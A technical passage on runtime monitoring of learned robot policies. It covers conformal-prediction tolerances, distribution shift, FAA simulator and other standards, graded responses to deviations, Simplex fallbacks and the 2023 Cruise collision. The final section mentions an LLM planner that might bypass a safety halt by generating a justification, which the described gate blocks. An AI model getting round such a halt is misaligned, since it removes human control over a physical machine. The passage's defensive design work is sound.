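where the 0.030 allows for having tested a finite number of starting states and the 0.95 comes from the confidence level. The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds from every individual starting state, while standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average.

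*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) combines calibration with a proof. A neural network converts the robot's state into features that change almost linearly, which makes them easier to control. Conformal prediction bounds the error each step can add. The controller is designed to shrink the existing error by a tenth at each step, so in the simplest case the total can't exceed ten times the one-step bound.

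That limit has to hold at every step, so they use a union bound. For 50 steps and an overall failure rate of 5%, each step may fail 0.1% of the time, which requires at least 999 scores. For a real flapping-wing drone, they got the scores from a simulation they had fitted to recorded flights, so the guarantee assumes that the simulated errors are exchangeable with the real ones.

In real flights around circles of radius 0.5 m, the drone's error stayed below the calculated bound. However, errors in converting between states and features alone contribute 0.94 to that bound. If the unit is metres, a drone hovering at the centre of the circle would also stay within the bound, because its error would be only 0.5 m.

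| | Constraint tightening | ReCORS | Conformal Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any plan that the model considers feasible | One learned policy | One controller following a set path |
| Calibration data | 100 planning problems | 1,000 trajectories | Simulated flights |
| Tests | Simulated car and drone | Seven simulated settings | Simulated car, real drone |
| Main gap in the guarantee | Ten plans stand in for all plans | The theorem needs coverage from every starting state | Simulated errors stand in for real ones |

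Conformal prediction can also supply the disturbance limit for a tube like those in "Certifying a tolerance by proof". In *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025), Muenprasitivej, Zhao and Chou use it to set a limit on the error in a walking robot's estimate of terrain height, then use that limit to calculate a tube for the motion of the robot's centre of mass. They tested the method on a simulated Digit robot.

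### New objects, worn joints and updated policies

New objects can break exchangeability even when the engineer has many recordings. Suppose the 99 descents consist of 11 with each of nine cups, and the robot now picks up a tenth cup. Descents with the same cup resemble each other, so the recordings provide only nine examples of how a descent with a new cup might go. Scoring each cup by its worst descent gives nine scores, which can support a limit no lower than 10%. For tasks absent from calibration, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* claims only that exchangeability holds approximately.

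Joint wear changes the errors gradually. Suppose the peak errors from healthy runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the tolerance is set so that 5% of them exceed it. If wear adds 1 mm to each peak, the share above the tolerance rises to 26%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in service. Hirano and Tsukamoto give a similar warning about hardware degradation.

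An updated policy may move the arm faster or along different paths, which immediately changes the scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses a version of this problem in which changing the safety margins changes the robots' behaviour and can invalidate the guarantee used to set those margins.

A shift can make the old tolerance too loose instead of causing more alarms. If the new policy moves more smoothly, errors in healthy runs shrink and small faults go undetected. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, so the alarm rate doesn't reveal the problem.

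### Remedies and what they assume

*Recalibration* repeats the procedure with recent runs and assumes that conditions will stay the same. The engineer must also keep the runs that raised false alarms. If a tolerance stops the worst 5% of healthy runs and the engineer recalibrates to 5% using only the rest, the new tolerance will flag 9.75% of all healthy runs, and the next round will make it stricter still. CheckVLA avoids this by collecting calibration runs in *shadow mode*, in which the monitor calculates risk but doesn't intervene.

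*Weighting* gives more influence to recordings that resemble the new conditions. It assumes that the engineer knows how the mix of runs has changed and that each kind of run still behaves as before. Suppose 90 recordings used light cups and 9 used heavy ones, but half of future cups will be heavy. If each light recording has a weight of 1, each heavy one should have a weight of 10, for a total of 180. A new heavy run adds 10, which is 5.3% of the new total. Since this is more than 5%, nine heavy recordings are too few for any finite tolerance to meet a 5% limit for that run.

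*Adding a margin* works if the engineer can put an upper limit on how much the change affects peak error. If an update can't alter the peak error of any run by more than 1 mm, adding 1 mm to the tolerance preserves the guarantee. The *Distributed Interactive* paper uses a similar approach, comparing each score before and after an update under the same random conditions. This limit may be hard to establish for a retrained neural network.

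*SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately perturbed runs in training and calibration, and reports that this can improve failure detection when conditions change. Doing so helps only if the perturbations resemble the changes the robot will meet.

*Adaptive thresholds* are adjusted in response to the errors while the robot works. For the cup, the software could lower the tolerance by 0.05 mm after every run that stays within it and raise it by 0.95 mm after every run that exceeds it. In the long run, about 5% of runs will exceed the tolerance, because any other rate would keep moving the tolerance up or down. The method doesn't assume exchangeability, but the errors must stay within some range, and the software must measure each run's peak error even after an alarm.

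The adaptive guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many exceedances may occur close together. Like VLA-Corrector's threshold, the tolerance will rise with a slowly growing error, so a worn joint can go undetected. The tolerance therefore still needs the fixed ceiling from the stopping calculation, and reaching that ceiling should prompt an inspection.

### A one-in-a-million claim

A robot that lowers 1,000 cups a day with a 5% false-alarm rate stops 50 normal descents a day. At 0.1% it stops one a day, and at one in a million it stops one about every three years.

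The last figure would require at least 999,999 recorded runs. If each descent takes 10 s including the reset, recording them would take 116 days of continuous operation. Reaching 95% confidence in the particular set of recordings would take about 3 million runs and 347 days. The joints would wear during that time, so the first and last runs might no longer be exchangeable.

With the minimum number of runs, the tolerance is the largest score in the set. If something knocked the cup 40 mm aside while it was still high above the basket, even in a single successful descent, the tolerance would be at least 40 mm, which is far too large to protect the cup near the rim.

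Simulation could produce a million runs quickly, but its rarest errors would have to match those of the real arm. Fitting a distribution to fewer recordings also requires an assumption about the rarest errors. If the peak errors average 4 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a normal distribution puts the one-in-a-million tolerance at about 8.8 mm, but 99 recordings can't show whether the real errors follow that distribution so far from the average.

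A designer might instead require two monitors to agree before the robot stops. If each has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, both will raise a false alarm in one healthy run in a million, and 999 recordings would be enough to calibrate them. But one cause, such as a change in lighting, may trigger both. FIPER requires two monitors to agree, and because their scores are not independent, Römer and colleagues claim only the false-alarm limit that each monitor has alone. Requiring agreement also lets the robot keep moving through any failure that only one monitor detects.

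## Tolerances set by standards and regulators

An engineer who certifies a tolerance from recordings still chooses which runs to record and how many exceedances to accept. A regulator or standards body can take those choices away from the people who build or sell the machine. What its approval is worth depends on what it has fixed:

- A *measurement procedure* makes results comparable but leaves open which results are good enough.
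- A *numerical limit* fixes how large a difference may be in a particular test.
- A *required response* fixes what people or software must do after a departure from the plan.
- *Approval of a whole product* permits its use for stated purposes, usually after many tests.

ISO 9283, the international standard for measuring the performance of industrial robot arms, sets no pass mark. In its test of path accuracy, an arm follows the same commanded path several times. The tester averages the measured paths and reports how far the average lies from the commanded path, a form of tracking error.

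Because path accuracy is calculated from the average of the runs, an arm that passes 6 mm to the left of its path in half the runs and 6 mm to the right in the other half would have perfect path accuracy, although it never came closer than 6 mm. The standard defines a separate figure for this spread, called path repeatability. A buyer needs both figures, and still has to work out whether the arm is good enough to lower a cup into a particular basket.

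### How the FAA qualifies flight simulators

Flight simulation has numerical limits as well as a procedure. Airline pilots do much of their training in simulators, and a simulator that climbs or stalls differently from the aircraft could teach them the wrong reactions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, therefore requires a simulator's responses to match recordings from the aircraft. The requirements are in *Part 60* of the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations.

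In an FAA flight simulator test, the simulator repeats a manoeuvre recorded in flight under the same conditions, and the operator plots both records over time. The flight data normally have to include the manufacturer's own flight tests. This comparison resembles post-execution verification, but its reference is the measured record rather than the prediction. The FAA treats the recorded flight as correct and tests the simulation against it, whereas when a robot's predicted and measured trajectories disagree, either may be wrong.

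An undated FAA copy of the test table gives these tolerances for three of the manoeuvres:

| Test | What the simulator repeats | Largest permitted differences |
|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | From releasing the brakes to at least 61 m above the ground | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 6 m of height |
| Normal landing | From at least 61 m above the ground until the nosewheel touches down | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 3 m or 10% of height |
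| Autopilot landing | The flare, the touchdown and, if the autopilot steers on the runway, the roll-out | 1.5 m in the height at which the flare begins, 0.5 s or 10% of the flare's duration, 0.7 m/s in the rate of descent at touchdown, 3 m sideways during the roll-out |

Pitch is how far the nose points up or down, the angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the flare is the raising of the nose just before touchdown. Some aircraft also have a limit on the force the pilot feels in the controls.

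If the real aircraft was at 40 m at a given moment during take-off, a simulator that shows 45 m at that moment is within the height tolerance, but one that shows 47 m is not. The operator has to repeat the test for a heavy aircraft and a light one, with the weight balanced differently in each.

Where the table offers two values, the operator may normally use the looser one. In the landing test, the height tolerance is therefore 10% of the aircraft's height when it is above 30 m, and 3 m when it is lower. When the real aircraft is 3 m above the runway, the simulated one could already be on the ground and still be within the height tolerance. The limits on airspeed and pitch still apply, and the autopilot test adds a limit on how hard the aircraft touches down. A position tolerance that stays constant until contact needs additional limits like these, as in the example of the cup near the rim.

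None of these numbers comes from a calculation of clearance or stopping distance. The FAA says it allows tolerances because mathematical models and reference data are often inexact. A 6 m difference in a simulator can't cause a collision, so the number specifies how faithful a training device has to be, and it would make no sense to apply it to a real aircraft or robot.

#### Tolerances that change with the test

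The FAA varies the form of the limit as well as its size. One test times the swings of the pilot's pitch control as it settles after being displaced and released. The permitted error is 10% for the first interval, 20% for the second and 30% for the third, with a minimum of 0.05 s. A small error in the first swing carries over into later ones, so a constant percentage would either be too loose at the start or fail good simulators at the end. The cup's tolerance grew with time for a similar reason.

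The FAA's numerical tolerances cover only part of a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift because it meets the air too steeply. As the aircraft approaches the stall, pitch, angle of attack and bank must each stay within 2° of the flight data. Between the stall warning and the stall itself, the 2° limit covers only pitch and angle of attack, while the roll and yaw rates need only show the correct trend and magnitude. Past the stall angle, the FAA applies no numerical tolerance and requires only that the simulator show the correct trend through the recovery. The motion beyond that point can depend on small differences in airflow, much as the cup's motion depends on which side of the rim it meets. Matching a trend is a weaker requirement, but a tight numerical tolerance there might reject accurate simulators.

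Gathering data at extreme angles for the stall test can endanger the test crew, so for some of those angles the FAA may accept data from an *engineering simulator*, which the aircraft's manufacturer uses for development. Robot engineers have the same problem when they record failures.

#### Guarding against empty agreement

The FAA forbids programming a simulator so that its model is correct only at the test points, which would let it pass without matching the aircraft in other manoeuvres. It also requires enough supporting data to show that the simulated and real aircraft were in the same condition. To show that a control force matches, for example, the operator must also record the airspeed, engine power, altitude and configuration. Otherwise the forces might agree because two errors cancelled.

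The FAA also tightens the limits when the reference data come from an engineering simulator, which is weaker evidence than a flight. The tolerance is then generally 40% of the usual one, according to eCFR. For the take-off, that reduces 3 knots to 1.2 knots and 6 m to 2.4 m. Both simulators run the same models, so their results should be nearly identical, and a difference of 5 m would suggest that someone had installed the model wrongly. But agreement within 2.4 m wouldn't show that the model matches the aircraft, because any error in the model would appear in both results. To address that risk, the FAA separately requires the engineering simulator's original models to have been fully validated against flight tests.

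Deciding whether a test passes still takes human judgement. A test fails when its results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance, and an operator who can't match the flight data throughout a manoeuvre may justify the difference with other related measurements. Judgement works here because specialists have time to study the plots. A robot that has to decide within 40 ms whether to keep lowering a cup needs a rule that requires no interpretation.

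### What keeps a simulator qualified

In addition to the tests, approval requires a pilot qualified on the aircraft, or on a similar one if the type is new, to fly the simulator and confirm that it handles like the aircraft within the normal operating range. The FAA then issues a Statement of Qualification, which identifies the aircraft and its configuration and approves the whole simulator, but only for the listed tasks.

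The operator repeats the objective tests every year and compares the results with a master record from the first evaluation. This comparison reveals gradual drift that a restarted prediction can hide. Suppose a simulator's engine noise grows 1.5 dB louder each year at every pitch. Each recording would be close to the previous year's, but the FAA limits the average difference from the initial evaluation to 2 dB for repeated sound tests. The simulator would therefore fail in the second year, when the difference reached 3 dB.

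That test limits the average difference and also doesn't allow the difference to exceed 5 dB in three neighbouring frequency bands. A large error in a single band can therefore pass, but a cluster of them or a general shift can't.

eCFR also lists what follows when something changes or breaks:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A part needed for a manoeuvre fails | Nobody may use the simulator for credited training in that manoeuvre, and the operator normally has 30 days to repair the part |
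| The operator changes software that affects how the simulated aircraft flies | The operator must notify the FAA before using the change in training, and the FAA may require a new evaluation |
| The operator moves the simulator to a different location | It loses its qualification automatically, however short the move, until it passes an evaluation or the FAA decides that none is necessary |
| The FAA finds that it no longer meets the standards | The operator can object, and the loss normally takes effect at least 30 days after the final notice, or at once in an emergency |

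The rule about moving makes sense even for a machine bolted to a floor, because dismantling and reinstalling it could disturb the alignment of its motion system or displays, and the earlier test results would not reflect the change. A robot arm has the same problem if its base shifts by 8 mm, but no regulator withdraws its tolerance when that happens.

### Tolerance limits and action limits

A faulty part stops a simulator from being used for some manoeuvres long before the whole machine loses its qualification. In radiotherapy, the response to a single measurement also depends on how large the error is. Before treating a patient with a complex radiation plan, medical physicists often deliver the plan to a measuring device and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. Task group 218 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends two limits for this comparison. The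 *tolerance limit* is the edge of normal variation, and physicists should investigate any result beyond it. The *action limit* is looser. Beyond it, the plan could harm the patient, so treatment should wait until the physicists have resolved the problem.

A single number often works poorly for both limits, because the limit that prompts an investigation depends on how much results vary when the system is working properly, while the limit that stops treatment depends on how much error is safe for the patient.

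A robot lowering the cup could use the same two limits. At 0.15 m/s, the stopping calculation allows a divergence of about 10 mm, and healthy descents stray by up to 6 mm, so the tolerance limit could be 6 mm and the action limit 10 mm. If a descent strayed by 8 mm, the robot would finish it and log the divergence, and a technician would look for the cause. If it strayed by 11 mm, the robot would stop. A single limit of 6 mm would stop the 8 mm descent even though it was within the 10 mm allowed, while a single limit of 10 mm would let it pass unlogged, so a camera mount that was working loose could go unnoticed.

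Wen and Wang's alert at 3 cm and stop at 10 cm are a version of this, with software doing the investigating.

The arrangement works only when there is a gap between the limits, so it doesn't work at 0.2 m/s, where the stopping calculation allows less variation than normally occurs.

Radiotherapy also has the advantage that physicists measure before the patient is treated, so they can investigate an error before it causes harm, although this takes time. A robot that detects an 11 mm error while moving a cup has to stop mid-motion, and choosing how to stop is a design problem (see "What to do when the tolerance is exceeded").

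### Drones and the duty to respond

Traffic rules for drones focus on the response to a deviation, since other aircraft need to know when a drone isn't where its operator said it would be. Under EU Regulation 2021/664, an operator must first obtain an authorisation for a planned flight in designated drone airspace, called *U-space*. The authorisation comes with thresholds for how far the drone may deviate from the plan.

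During the flight, a service provider must compare the drone's position with the authorised plan. If the drone deviates from the plan by more than a threshold, the provider must alert the drone's operator, nearby drone operators, other service providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic controllers. The regulation does not fix one threshold distance for every drone and every flight.

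A drone's authorised volume resembles the tube around a robot's predicted trajectory. A robot's software usually uses the tube to decide when to stop. The drone's volume is also used by others to determine which airspace to avoid, so an undetected departure endangers people who planned around it. Stopping may not remove the danger, because a drone hovering outside its volume still obstructs other airspace users.

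In the United States, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published proposed rules on 7 August 2025 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), the proposal would replace individual waivers with two new sets of rules, Part 108 for drone operations and Part 146 for companies that provide supporting services.

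The FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Its content was not public at that stage. The rule was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Any limit in the 2025 proposal was therefore not yet a legal requirement, and the final text may differ.

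### Robots run by learned policies

No rule in force appears to set a numerical limit on how far a robot run by a learned policy may diverge from its predicted trajectory. The rules that apply to such robots mostly limit other things.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts, one on the robot and one on its installation, address topics such as stopping, restricting the robot's space and speed, and keeping people out of danger. Where a robot may touch a person, the designer must keep force and pressure below limits that depend on the part of the body. Those limits apply whether or not a model predicted the contact, so they cover cases where the gripper presses hard but the prediction error stays small.

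A robot can meet all of these requirements and still fail at its task. A VLA policy that moves slowly, stays inside its permitted area and never pushes hard could drop every cup on the floor without breaking a safety limit. ISO 10218 covers protecting people from the robot, not the accuracy of the robot's predictions.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, comes closer to the subject, with requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. This limits the machine's overall range of action, not how far a movement may deviate from its prediction. A robot that drops a cup on the rim of a basket instead of inside it is still well within its movement space. The requirement to stay within the defined task could rule out more, but it excludes very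 little if the manufacturer defines the task as "household work".

The EU's AI Act is no more specific about movement. It requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but does not define that level in millimetres for a robot arm.

Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* recommends assessing the robot, its sensors, its software and its surroundings as one system. Every material change, including a model update or a new operating environment, would require repeating tests and documenting a decision that the robot remains within its approved conditions. It also warns that a separate safety layer may confirm the policy's mistake if the same pallet blocks the camera view both rely on. It proposes no numerical tolerance and notes that a warehouse arm, a surgical robot and an autonomous vehicle need different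 controls.

### What the older sectors have

A regulator that wanted to copy Part 60 for general-purpose robots would find several of its foundations missing:

| | Flight simulator | General-purpose robot with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Movements to test | A fixed list, such as a normal take-off at two weights | Whatever the user asks for |
| Reference data | Recorded flights of the same type of aircraft | Often none for a new object or room |
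| Operating range | The weights, speeds and configurations of one aircraft type | Changes with every household or workplace |
| Effect of an update | Confined to the aircraft model, and repeatable tests can find it | May alter any movement the robot makes |

The reference data may be the hardest of these to supply. An aircraft type flies in much the same way for decades, so one expensive set of test flights can serve many simulators. Nobody has reference data for lifting a particular wet towel from a particular sink, and two good attempts may follow quite different paths. A regulator could instead require the robot to match its own prediction, but then a manufacturer could pass by making vague predictions or avoiding difficult movements.

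A narrower approval is already feasible. A regulator could list a few dozen movements, such as lowering a standard weight into a standard opening, and measure the results with an external camera. This would test the arm, its sensors and the accuracy of its predictions under known conditions. The approval would cover those movements and similar ones, just as a simulator's statement covers named tasks. It would provide little evidence of how the robot would handle a request to clear the table.

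A single official tolerance would be a mistake for open-ended work, because different movements need different tolerances. A regulator could instead approve the method for setting each one. The manufacturer would have to show where the clearance figure comes from, measure the reaction time and braking distance, and prevent the policy from raising the resulting ceiling. An inspector could check all three on a real robot without knowing what its owner would ask it to do.

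## What to do when the tolerance is exceeded

When a robot exceeds its tolerance, the response can range from a small corrective movement to cutting the power. The table orders the responses by how much control over the robot's movement they take away from the policy.

| Response | Size and growth of the exceedance | Likely cause | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and continue | Slightly over the tolerance and steady | Ordinary motion error, such as wheel slip | Enough for another movement |
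| Slow down | Growing slowly | Unclear, perhaps late or noisy readings | Short, but slowing may extend it |
| Hold | Any size, if it stops growing when the robot stops | Missing or outdated measurements | Plenty once the robot is still |
| Replan | Too large for the old plan to work | An object slipped or someone moved it | Enough to compute a new plan |
| Retreat | Growing because of where the robot is | An obstacle ahead or soft ground | Enough to back out along a clear path |
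| Switch to a fallback | Large or growing fast | The policy or its model | Too little to investigate |
| Hand over to a person | Repeated or unexplained | Unknown after the robot's own checks | Minutes, in a position where the robot can safely wait |
| Shut down | Any size, if the robot no longer obeys commands | A fault in the motors or controller | None needed, if the robot is safe without power |

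A robot doesn't have to try these responses in order. For example, if a cup is already pressing on the rim of the basket, slowing the descent only delays the damage.

The time left is easy to estimate when the error grows steadily:

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{\text{largest safe error} - \text{present error}}{\text{rate of growth}}$$

Suppose the cup drifts sideways at 18 mm/s and the alarm comes at 10 mm. With 25 mm of clearance and 3 mm of possible measurement error, the largest safe reading is 22 mm, so the robot has $12/18 \approx 0.67$ s to respond after the alarm. CheckVLA needs about 0.3 s to rewrite an action chunk, which fits within that time. A call to Auriga's model takes about 24 s, so the arm would have to stop first.

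Slowing down extends the time left only if the arm's own motion is causing the drift. If the arm is following a slightly tilted path, halving its speed halves the rate of drift and doubles the time left. The drift continues at the same rate if a person is pushing the arm.

### Correcting a small error

*AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wireless-network laboratory where a low-cost wheeled robot carries out experiments. The robot's cameras detect printed markers at known places, and a central computer calculates the robot's position from them. In one overnight run, the computer sent the robot on a 2.000 m move across the bump in a doorway. The robot ended 0.209 m from its target, beyond the 0.150 m that triggers a correction. The computer then ordered a second move of 0.209 m, which left an error of 0.065 m. The two moves and their measurements took 71 s.

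The conditions suited a correction because the robot was standing still on a floor, its position estimate had high confidence, and the script left 180 s between movements. None of these conditions apply to a cup resting on a rim.

The correction was less accurate relative to its length than the original move. The original move had an error of 0.209 m, about 10% of 2.000 m, while the correction had an error of 0.065 m, or 31% of 0.209 m. Part of the error probably comes from turning or from the position estimate and doesn't shrink with the distance travelled. Further corrections would then soon stop helping, so a robot needs a limit on how many it may attempt.

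Of the 119 scripted movements completed in that run, nine needed a correction, and all nine passed afterwards. The log should keep the original errors as well as the final ones. If a wheel wears down, the corrections may keep hiding the wear, but a cumulative sum of the original errors would reveal it.

About six hours into the run, the robot crossed the doorway again and its cameras detected only two markers, only one of them usable. The computer could not calculate a position. It ended the run rather than continuing as if the robot had reached its target, and it saved the marker readings, the failed calculation and the reason for stopping. Stopping was the right choice because a correction calculated from an unreliable position might have made the error worse.

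### Slowing down and holding

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a graded response for VLA policies. Their software compares the motion visible in the camera images with the motion that the joint readings and recent actions imply. One part of the software judges this match, and another judges the policy's next actions. Each can reduce the motion by a factor $\lambda$ and limit the number of actions $h$ before the policy runs again:

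$$\text{motion} = \lambda_1\lambda_2 \times \text{planned motion} \qquad h = \min(h_1, h_2)$$

If the factors are 0.8 and 0.5, each action moves the arm 40% as far as planned. If the limits are 10 and 4 actions, the policy runs again after 4. Either part can also trigger a hold, which sets the motion to zero but keeps the last gripper command, so the arm doesn't drop what it is carrying.

Yu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, in simulation. When the camera images lagged three frames behind the robot, the success rate rose from 76.2% without protection to 86.0% with it. A simpler rule, which held the robot whenever the images were old, reduced success to zero because the delay never ended and the robot was never released. Limiting and smoothing every action also reduced success, from 93.0% to 82.2% in runs without disturbance.

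Grading made little difference when the policy's actions drifted. ActFovea succeeded in 90.1% of those runs, compared with 89.9% for a robot that simply replanned at short intervals.

In another test, the cameras kept returning the same frozen image, so the robot had no current view of its task. ActFovea detected this in all 2,000 runs and ended the task after an average of two more small actions. Without the hold and the safe ending, the robot carried out 259 more actions on average. The simpler hold rule kept the arm still most of the time, but Yu and colleagues counted all its runs as unprotected because it never ended the task. A robot that waits without reporting a failure may go unnoticed for hours, so this seems reasonable even though the arm barely moved. Yu and colleagues don't claim that ActFovea is guaranteed to prevent collisions.

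The designer also has to decide which position the arm should hold. If the cup is stuck on the rim, a soft arm that holds its commanded position keeps pushing with about 36 N. Resetting the command to the measured position reduces this force to almost zero.

### Replanning and retreating

Replanning makes sense when the robot's position is known but the rest of its plan is no longer usable. After a missed grasp, for example, lifting the gripper as planned would achieve nothing, but a second attempt might work.

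Detecting a problem without a way to repair it can be worse than not checking at all. *Runtime plan verification* (2026), a set of reading notes, reports such a result for SV-VLA, a system that checks long action chunks while the robot executes them. The full system succeeded in 90.9% of LIBERO runs, compared with 79.5% without any checks and 15.5% with checks but no replanning. These figures are second-hand and still need to be checked against the SV-VLA paper. If they are right, the checks must have changed what the robot did, because only logging their results would have left success at 79.5%. The robot may have abandoned its old plan without having a new one.

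*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of recovery, from a real two-armed robot that packs reels into a tote. It trained a network to classify camera images by task stage, failure and completion. The network learned partly by predicting future image features from the robot's commands, but in use it doesn't compare a prediction with a measurement. The method is therefore related to post-execution verification but not an example of it, and the results mainly show how well a robot can recover after a failure is detected.

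| | Real reel packing | Simulated tool sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the trials | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Recoveries that succeeded | 13 | 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |

On the real robot, 13 of 18 failures (72%) ended in recovery. Of the other five, the monitor missed three, and the recovery attempt failed in two. Each recovery can have saved at most one trial, so at most 13 of the 35 completed trials succeeded because of a recovery. The monitor triggered no false recoveries, but with only 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial.

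The engineers had prepared the recovery behaviours in advance. This probably helped, since FAVOR detected failures well but gained little from its newly written instructions. Recoveries are harder to prepare for a household robot, which may fail in ways its designers never considered.

Retreating helps when waiting would make things worse. The Mars rover Opportunity backed out of soft sand after its slip check, because driving on would have buried its wheels. Similarly, an arm whose cup has landed on the rim could lift it back along the path it came down. That path was clear on the way down but may not be now. If a finger has caught under the basket's handle, lifting the arm will also lift the basket, so the retreat should be slow and have its own force limit.

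### When stopping does harm

A stationary robot is not always a safe one. Consider a walking robot that freezes halfway through a step. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $h$ above the ground, its motion would carry it to a point

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

ahead of that mass, where $v$ is its speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot can come to rest without another step only if its supporting foot reaches at least that far. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, $d$ is 15 cm. If the toes are only 10 cm ahead, the robot will fall unless it takes another step. At 0.3 m/s, $d$ is 9 cm and it can stop where it is.

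A drone can hover only while it has power and a usable position estimate. Cutting its motors at a height of 20 m would make it hit the ground at about 20 m/s. If the estimate is drifting, holding the estimated position will move the drone.

Cutting power to an arm that carries a load may let the load fall before the brakes close. If the brakes take 50 ms, the load can fall about 12 mm. A gripper that needs power to stay closed, or a suction cup that needs a pump, may drop the load entirely.

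IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop:

- *Category 0* removes power from the motors immediately.
- *Category 1* uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- *Category 2* uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and leaves it on.

Holding a pose is a category 2 stop. It suits an arm with a heavy load and a working controller, but if the arm is trapping someone's hand, the motors may keep pressing. Under IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a person who presses the button may be trying to stop the controller itself. Removing power doesn't necessarily free the hand either, since closed brakes can hold the arm against it, so the designer has to provide a way to release the brakes without dropping the load.

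### Switching to a simpler controller

When the learned policy may have caused the deviation, replanning with it can repeat the mistake. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable but complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify and that can override it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, credit Simplex with pioneering this kind of override.

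In normal use, the complex controller moves the robot. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. Separate decision software allows the complex controller to continue only if every state the robot could reach before the next check is in that set. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a drone flies towards a building at 10 m/s, and its simple controller can brake at 4 m/s². It needs $10^2/(2 \times 4) = 12.5$ m to stop. If the software checks every 0.5 s, the drone could fly another 5 m before the next check, so the software must switch to the simple controller at least 17.5 m from the building. This assumes that the drone doesn't speed up between checks. ModelPlex uses a rule of the same form for a robot approaching a box.

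The divergence error can't replace this calculation. A drone that perfectly follows a bad plan into the building has no divergence, while one that is 3 m off its path over an empty field may have plenty of room to brake. Exceeding the tolerance is a good reason to suspect the policy, but the recoverable set determines how long the robot can wait before it switches.

The simple controller also needs correct measurements. If both controllers use the same wrong position, the verified one will respond wrongly even when it works as designed. The two inertial units on Ariane 5 flight VA241 in 2018 shared an error in this way because both had received the same wrong alignment angle. The simple controller must also suit the robot's body. For the walking robot at 0.5 m/s, the verified fallback would be to take the next step and then stand still.

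Qin and colleagues tested a broader version of this separation in simulation. Their software sits between a robot agent and its abilities, monitors execution, and can return the robot to an earlier state or call a person. When conditions drifted during execution, the software reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. Returning to an earlier state works for software settings and some arm positions, but it can't reverse physical damage such as a broken glass.

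### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Stopping when in doubt seems like a sensible rule for a car. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but still hit her.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated, and Cruise published the firm's technical report in January 2024. The taxi's software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so after its initial stop the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, at up to about 12 km/h. One of its cameras had her legs in view, and the software briefly detected them, but it didn't classify or track her after the impact. The taxi stopped after its software detected an imbalance among the wheels.

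Staying still after the initial stop would have prevented the dragging. But the rule might not have helped, because it applies only when the software is in doubt, and the software had reached a definite but wrong conclusion.

The designers had a reason to make the car pull over after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But that doesn't justify driving on before the car has established what it hit and where that person or object is now. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

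A better rule would be for the car to stay still after any contact until there is positive evidence that moving is safe. The evidence should come from a source that can contradict the collision classifier, such as a camera view under the car or a remote operator who has seen the images. Under this rule, the pedestrian's disappearance from view would have been a reason to wait, because the car had detected her just before the impact.

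An alarm needs to be early as well as correct. The wheel imbalance was a real mismatch between expected and measured motion, and detecting it stopped the car, but only after the car had dragged the pedestrian for several metres.

The stopping rule needs exceptions for places where staying still is clearly worse than moving, such as a railway crossing with a train approaching. The stop also has to trigger an immediate call for help, because a car that has stopped on top of someone is not in a safe final state.

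### Stopping until a person intervenes

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter response than ActFovea's. Before a task begins, the system writes a *task safety contract* listing conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and dangers that require an immediate halt. The system checks these conditions before and after each action. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't bypass the stop by generating a justification.

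This prevents a serious mistake that ActFovea's hold could allow. ActFovea releases the hold after enough fresh images, even if no one has found out what went wrong. That is reasonable for a delayed camera, since fresh images fix the problem, but it would be a poor rule after an arm has hit a person, because a clear view doesn't show that the next movement is safe.

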